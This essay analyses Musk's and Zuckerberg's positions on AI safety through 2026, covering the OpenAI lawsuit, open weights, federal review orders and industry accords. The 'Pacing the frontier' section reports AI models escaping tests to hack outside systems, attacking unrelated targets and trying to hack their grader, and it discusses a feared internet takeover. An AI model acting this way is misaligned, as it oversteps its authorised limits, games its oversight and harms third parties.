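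The institute campaigns for a pause in AI development, so its standards are probably strict. It has no obvious reason to be harder on Musk than on Zuckerberg, since Musk signed its 2023 letter. One of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, had just appeared as an expert witness for Musk in the OpenAI case. Meta answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not. When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, it received what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

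xAI's dealings with regulators are more mixed. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole code. That is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, since he has mostly argued for rules against catastrophe. But xAI also sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In 2017 Musk had wanted government to gain insight into AI before it wrote rules. Training data is only a small part of what a government would need to know about AI, but disclosing it would have provided some of that insight.

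### Musk and open weights

Musk is closer to Zuckerberg on openness than their quarrel suggests. In March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for, among other things, keeping its work secret, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. When Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, Musk called it impressive and said Zuckerberg deserved credit for open-sourcing it. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling a newer model.

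xAI released its old models and kept its best ones closed. Meta, which gave away its most capable model in 2024, had adopted a similar policy by October 2026, when it opened Muse Spark and withheld Muse Wonder. Releasing a model is less dangerous when stronger ones are already available, but it also does less to spread power, which is the benefit Musk and Zuckerberg both claim for openness.

Musk and Zuckerberg are also inconsistent about distillation. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using the model to train other companies' general-purpose models. Yet when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "partly" and said that AI companies generally did this, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Zuckerberg has defended distillation too, which is similarly inconsistent with Meta's own licence.

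### The complaints against OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman on 29 February 2024, in a California state court. He said he had given money, time and help with recruiting on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit "dedicated to creating safe, open-source AGI for public benefit" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. He argued that OpenAI had broken that founding agreement by keeping GPT-4 secret and working closely with Microsoft.

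Musk asked the court to enforce the agreement and to decide whether GPT-4 might already be AGI, a finding that could have affected Microsoft's rights to the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024). He also wanted OpenAI to keep publishing its research. He sought repayment of profits, according to Goldman and Fung's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman for breach of contract* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024).

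The complaint treated safety and openness as parts of the same promise, but they can conflict. If AGI might kill everyone, publishing the means to build it needs a justification. Zuckerberg offered one five months after the complaint, in his essay on open-source AI. OpenAI's founders had discussed this conflict privately. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released after Musk sued, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should share in the benefits but that the science could stay secret. Musk replied "Yup". His reply badly weakens the claim that he had relied on a promise of open research, though it does not show that he agreed to a for-profit company.

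Musk withdrew this suit in June 2024 and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. According to OpenAI (2026), the new suit originally contained 26 claims, four of which were still due for trial in April 2026. Musk dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, alleging that they had profited unfairly as a result.

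Musk also changed the remedies he sought. In his notice of January 2026, he mostly asked for money and did not say that any of it would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI litigation, pointed out. On 7 April he filed an amended notice, asking that everything he recovered, up to $134 billion, go to the nonprofit and that OpenAI return to nonprofit status. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), he also sought to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. Under his proposal, the court would have kept the power to punish OpenAI if a later product release, fundraising round or corporate deal broke its commitments.

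OpenAI objected that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not replace it just before trial. The new request countered the suspicion that he was suing to enrich himself. It would also have let a judge supervise OpenAI, xAI's most direct competitor.

### Musk's testimony on AI risk

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and Musk was the first witness. Roytburg (2026) reported that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" and compared the bad outcome to *The Terminator* and the good one to *Star Trek*. He also said that the people who build AGI should not have to produce financial returns.

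OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AI was dangerous, but asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same risk. He maintained that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. That objection to converting charities is reasonable, but it does not make OpenAI more dangerous than xAI. Musk also knew little about OpenAI's precautions. When Savitt asked about its "safety card", an informal name for the report that accompanies a new model, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

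Savitt's other line of attack concerned control. In 2017 the founders had considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority interest and could have filled four of twelve board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk said new investors would soon have diluted his share. He also conceded that he had given OpenAI $38 million, far short of the $1 billion it had announced as his commitment in 2015. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk was by then raising much the same objection to control by Altman.

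Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the larger argument about AI out of the case as far as she could. She told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She also said that Musk was building a company in the same field, and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). Russell could testify about AI safety but not give his opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was, according to Piedmont Exedra.

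### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He sued in August 2024, so his case was in time only if that period began in August 2021 or later. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in 2019, the year Microsoft began to invest, and Musk testified that he had started to lose trust in the other founders around 2017. These dates weakened his case, although his distrust does not show that he knew then of a broken promise.

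The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust. The jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) noted. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had created such a trust or breached it.

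Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves and that the only question was when, the issue the jury had just decided against him. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, so he faces a difficult appeal. In August, xAI filed a brief with the Ninth Circuit in a separate case accusing OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

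### Meta's letter and Musk's text to Zuckerberg

In December 2024, while the lawsuit was under way, Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that investors in other start-ups would copy the move, using a charity's tax advantages early on and taking the profits later. It also endorsed Musk as a suitable person to represent the public's interest in the matter. The argument about charities has merit, but Meta was competing with OpenAI for researchers and users, and stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money.

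On 3 February 2025 Zuckerberg texted Musk, who was then cutting federal spending for President Trump, to offer help. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg would consider joining a group bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Zuckerberg suggested they talk about it, and Musk said he would call the next day. Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, reported the exchange from court records. A week after the texts, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or joined the bid.

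Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its plan to convert, so the offer may have been partly meant to obstruct that plan or raise the price the charity would receive. But if the offer had succeeded, Musk would have controlled two of the leading AI companies. If Zuckerberg had taken part, three competitors would have shared an interest in OpenAI's technology, which fits poorly with the argument he made in 2026 for several independent laboratories that check one another. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025.

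## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI, and who was right in 2017

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have let the federal government examine the most capable AI models before their release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. News outlets soon reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had both helped to stop it.

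The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had withheld it from the public. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that most of the leaked draft told federal agencies to improve their own defences. The draft also created a voluntary procedure for AI companies. A developer could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold using classified tests. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government and some "trusted partners" early access to find and repair vulnerabilities. The government could have had access to a model for up to 90 days before its public release. One clause ruled out compulsory licensing.

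In 2017 Musk wanted a regulator that could make companies slow down. The draft would not have given the government that power, but it would have provided some of the "insight" he thought should come before rules.

The clearest evidence about who changed Trump's mind concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites reports from Politico and other outlets that Sacks called Trump that morning and warned that the review would slow American companies in their race with China. Sacks also worried that a later government could make the review compulsory.

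Accounts of Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles conflict. The Washington Post reported that calls from all three men had persuaded Trump not to sign the executive order. Unnamed people similarly told Semafor that Musk and others had appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office. Musk replied, "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order", and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise told reporters that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after he dropped the order.

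Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* placed all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This timing is compatible with the denials if Trump had already made up his mind when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him on Thursday. The Post's and Semafor's claim that the two men changed his mind contradicts the denials. That claim relies on anonymous sources, and the denials come from people with an interest in the answer, so Musk's and Zuckerberg's influence remains disputed. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

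Trump signed an order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, but that the government's access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes this as access a month before public release. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), however, the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait longer. If Musk and Zuckerberg did lobby against the order, they and Sacks gained a twelve-day delay and perhaps the shorter review.

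Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that even a voluntary review has drawbacks. A laboratory that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and officials who choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others. They still preferred voluntary review because a government without a settled procedure would have to improvise one after a serious attack and would probably overreach. That adds to Musk's 2017 argument, since regulation that comes after the harm may be worse as well as late. Zuckerberg proposed in his August essay that laboratories give the government early versions of their models, which is close to what he had reportedly opposed in May.

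### Pacing the frontier

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Other companies then found similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.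 CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

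He wanted each leading laboratory to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to that. He also wanted laboratories in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might hinder an agreement, and he wanted those countries to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

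*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk backed the essay within hours, commenting "Dario is right". Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, but Musk's comment did not commit xAI to any action.

Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September. He wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, and can do so on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His reasons were that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and had not called on anyone else to wait.

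Zuckerberg and Amodei agreed on more than the headlines suggested. In the same post, Zuckerberg (2026) called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that Meta already used them in several areas. He repeated that laboratories should commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. But he disagreed that laboratories needed to slow down together.

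Musk said in 2017 that a company that slows down alone loses to one that doesn't. Zuckerberg replied that a company that releases an unsafe system also loses. Both pressures are real, and which is stronger depends on who is harmed. Customers can punish a company whose agent spends their money badly, but they could not have punished OpenAI in advance for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was an outsider and the public could not yet use the model.

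Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company can pay. Suppose a delay costs a laboratory $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents an expected $3 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile overall. But if courts could recover at most $50 billion from the laboratory, waiting saves it only $500 million on average, so it has a financial reason not to wait. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. An agreement could lower the cost of waiting, because a laboratory loses fewer customers if its rivals wait too.

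Meta's delay is some evidence for Zuckerberg. Muse still became one of the first popular AI personal assistants, so waiting does not seem to have hurt Meta much. But Meta delayed one consumer product, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the development of more capable models. OpenAI's conduct can support either man. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which a laboratory can evidently do alone. A day later, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the break-ins.

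### Musk's proposal and Zuckerberg's accord

Musk no longer put his main hope in a government regulator. In an interview with The Economist that summer, he said an official without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. He suggested that competitors review each new model for "a week or two", because they understand the technology and "have an incentive to keep the others honest". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported the proposal.

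Rivals would probably find faults that a civil servant would miss, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults and to learn what they could from the model. That is awkward for companies that accuse one another of stealing trade secrets, as xAI has accused OpenAI. Or rivals might go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Musk's proposal would also need someone to decide what happens when the reviewers object and the owner wants to go ahead. And a review just before release would come too late to prevent accidents like those of 2026, which happened while companies were still testing.

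On 29 September, Trump and the industry's leaders agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch where Musk sat beside the president. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg circulated the draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

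The one-page accord asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. It has no penalties or timetable. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord was much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Musk's, yet Musk's company signed it. Zuckerberg had also moved a little. Two weeks after arguing that each laboratory could look after itself, he had drafted common commitments for all of them.

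Both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also argued that market pressure can improve safety, because recruits and customers favour careful companies and competitors then copy them. So he accepted much of Zuckerberg's account of incentives, but thought the incentives were not enough without rules.

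### Testing the claims of 2017

Zuckerberg's 2017 forecast that AI would greatly improve people's lives runs until the summer of 2027. Self-driving cars, one of his examples, are now good evidence for it. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

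Waymo did this analysis itself. Journeys were not randomly assigned to robots or people, so the result depends on how well the human crash rates match the roads and conditions in which Waymo drives. The difference is large enough to remain even if the comparison is off by a fair amount. But Zuckerberg had spoken of removing a leading cause of death, and 270 million miles are too few to measure a fall in deaths with any confidence, because there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

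Waymo's record does not support his claim that people who argued against AI were arguing against such benefits, because Waymo achieved it under regulators who can restrict where its cars go. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, though Waymo said nobody was hurt. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so they would leave Waymo's cars on the road. He also said companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the value of existing AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If that is even roughly right, a slowdown would postpone some benefits but leave many available.

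Zuckerberg's 2017 claim about medical diagnosis is harder to judge. He said AI was already helping with it, but he made no forecast and named no disease or rate of improvement that anyone could check later. The two camps also don't divide over whether to expect large medical benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he still wants to slow its development.

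Musk's most testable claim, that governments regulate only after people get hurt, was too pessimistic if taken literally. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, both before any AI catastrophe. Trump's June order followed the announcement of a dangerous capability rather than an attack that used it. California's decision about Waymo is another exception, although Musk had put cars among the products for which late regulation was acceptable.

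Musk was closer to the truth about how much it takes to get people to act. The 2023 letter he signed did not produce a pause. Three years later, the break-ins helped persuade the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to support a slowdown. The break-ins were a visible warning, but they hurt no one and caused little economic damage. The federal government adopted a voluntary accord rather than binding rules in response to what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

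None of this settles whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Waymo's figures measure frequent accidents, which engineers can study and correct, whereas nobody could correct the mistakes behind an existential catastrophe after it happened. Humanity's survival until 2026 is also little evidence against Musk, because he was warning about systems more powerful than any that existed in 2017. Someone who put the eventual risk at 20 per cent and someone who put it close to zero would both have expected humanity to be here now.

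The break-ins are better evidence about the danger, but they are also limited. They show that capable models can attack people nobody told them to attack, and that their developers may fail to contain them, which makes one part of Musk's worry more credible. They do not show that such systems could defeat everyone who tried to stop them, or that developers cannot correct the behaviour in time. Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover assumes that capabilities will grow quickly and alignment will not keep up, which is what the two sides disagree about.

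### What commentators have made of the quarrel

Cade Metz of The New York Times traced the disagreement further back in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). He described a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in November 2014, where Facebook's AI researchers tried and failed to convince Musk that his fears were mistaken. Metz was writing too early to judge the outcome.

Few writers have compared the two men's predictions since then. Most coverage of the Senate forum in 2023 treated them as two executives among many, and in 2026 writers have usually contrasted Zuckerberg with Amodei. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) credited Altman and Amodei with a long record of concern about AI but mentioned Musk only as another supporter of pacing. Quiroz-Gutierrez grouped Zuckerberg with Huang, who had told companies to "run as fast as they can" unless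 they found a product unsafe.

A defender of Musk could say that he saw in 2017 why laboratories would struggle to slow down alone. By September 2026, two of the leading laboratories were asking for coordination. His warning that AI might do serious damage before governments were ready also looks more reasonable after the break-ins. His own conduct weakens this defense, since xAI has a poor safety record and he has not explained how his support for a slowdown would change it.

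Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense even in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that was true of GPT-4, a regulator that slowed companies down in 2017 would have learned even less from the delay. Zuckerberg could therefore have been right to oppose a slowdown then, although that would not make him right in 2026, when Amodei thinks researchers could use the time well. Amodei's reasoning is also not an argument against Musk's more modest request that government start by learning about the technology.

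Other writers have looked to the two men's businesses for an explanation. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, saw Zuckerberg's September post as part of an effort to keep rules from hindering Meta while it caught up with its competitors. Yank-Jacobs thought Zuckerberg's August essay could be either cynical cover for Meta's interests or a sincere expression of confused values, and pointed out that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power. The same suspicion applies to Musk, who was already setting up xAI when he signed the 2023 letter, and to Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

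However, self-interest explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. Meta and xAI were both trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, but Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown and Musk supported one. A company that is behind might gain if the leading companies wait for it, or lose if an agreement limits everyone's progress, so a critic can find a selfish motive for either position.
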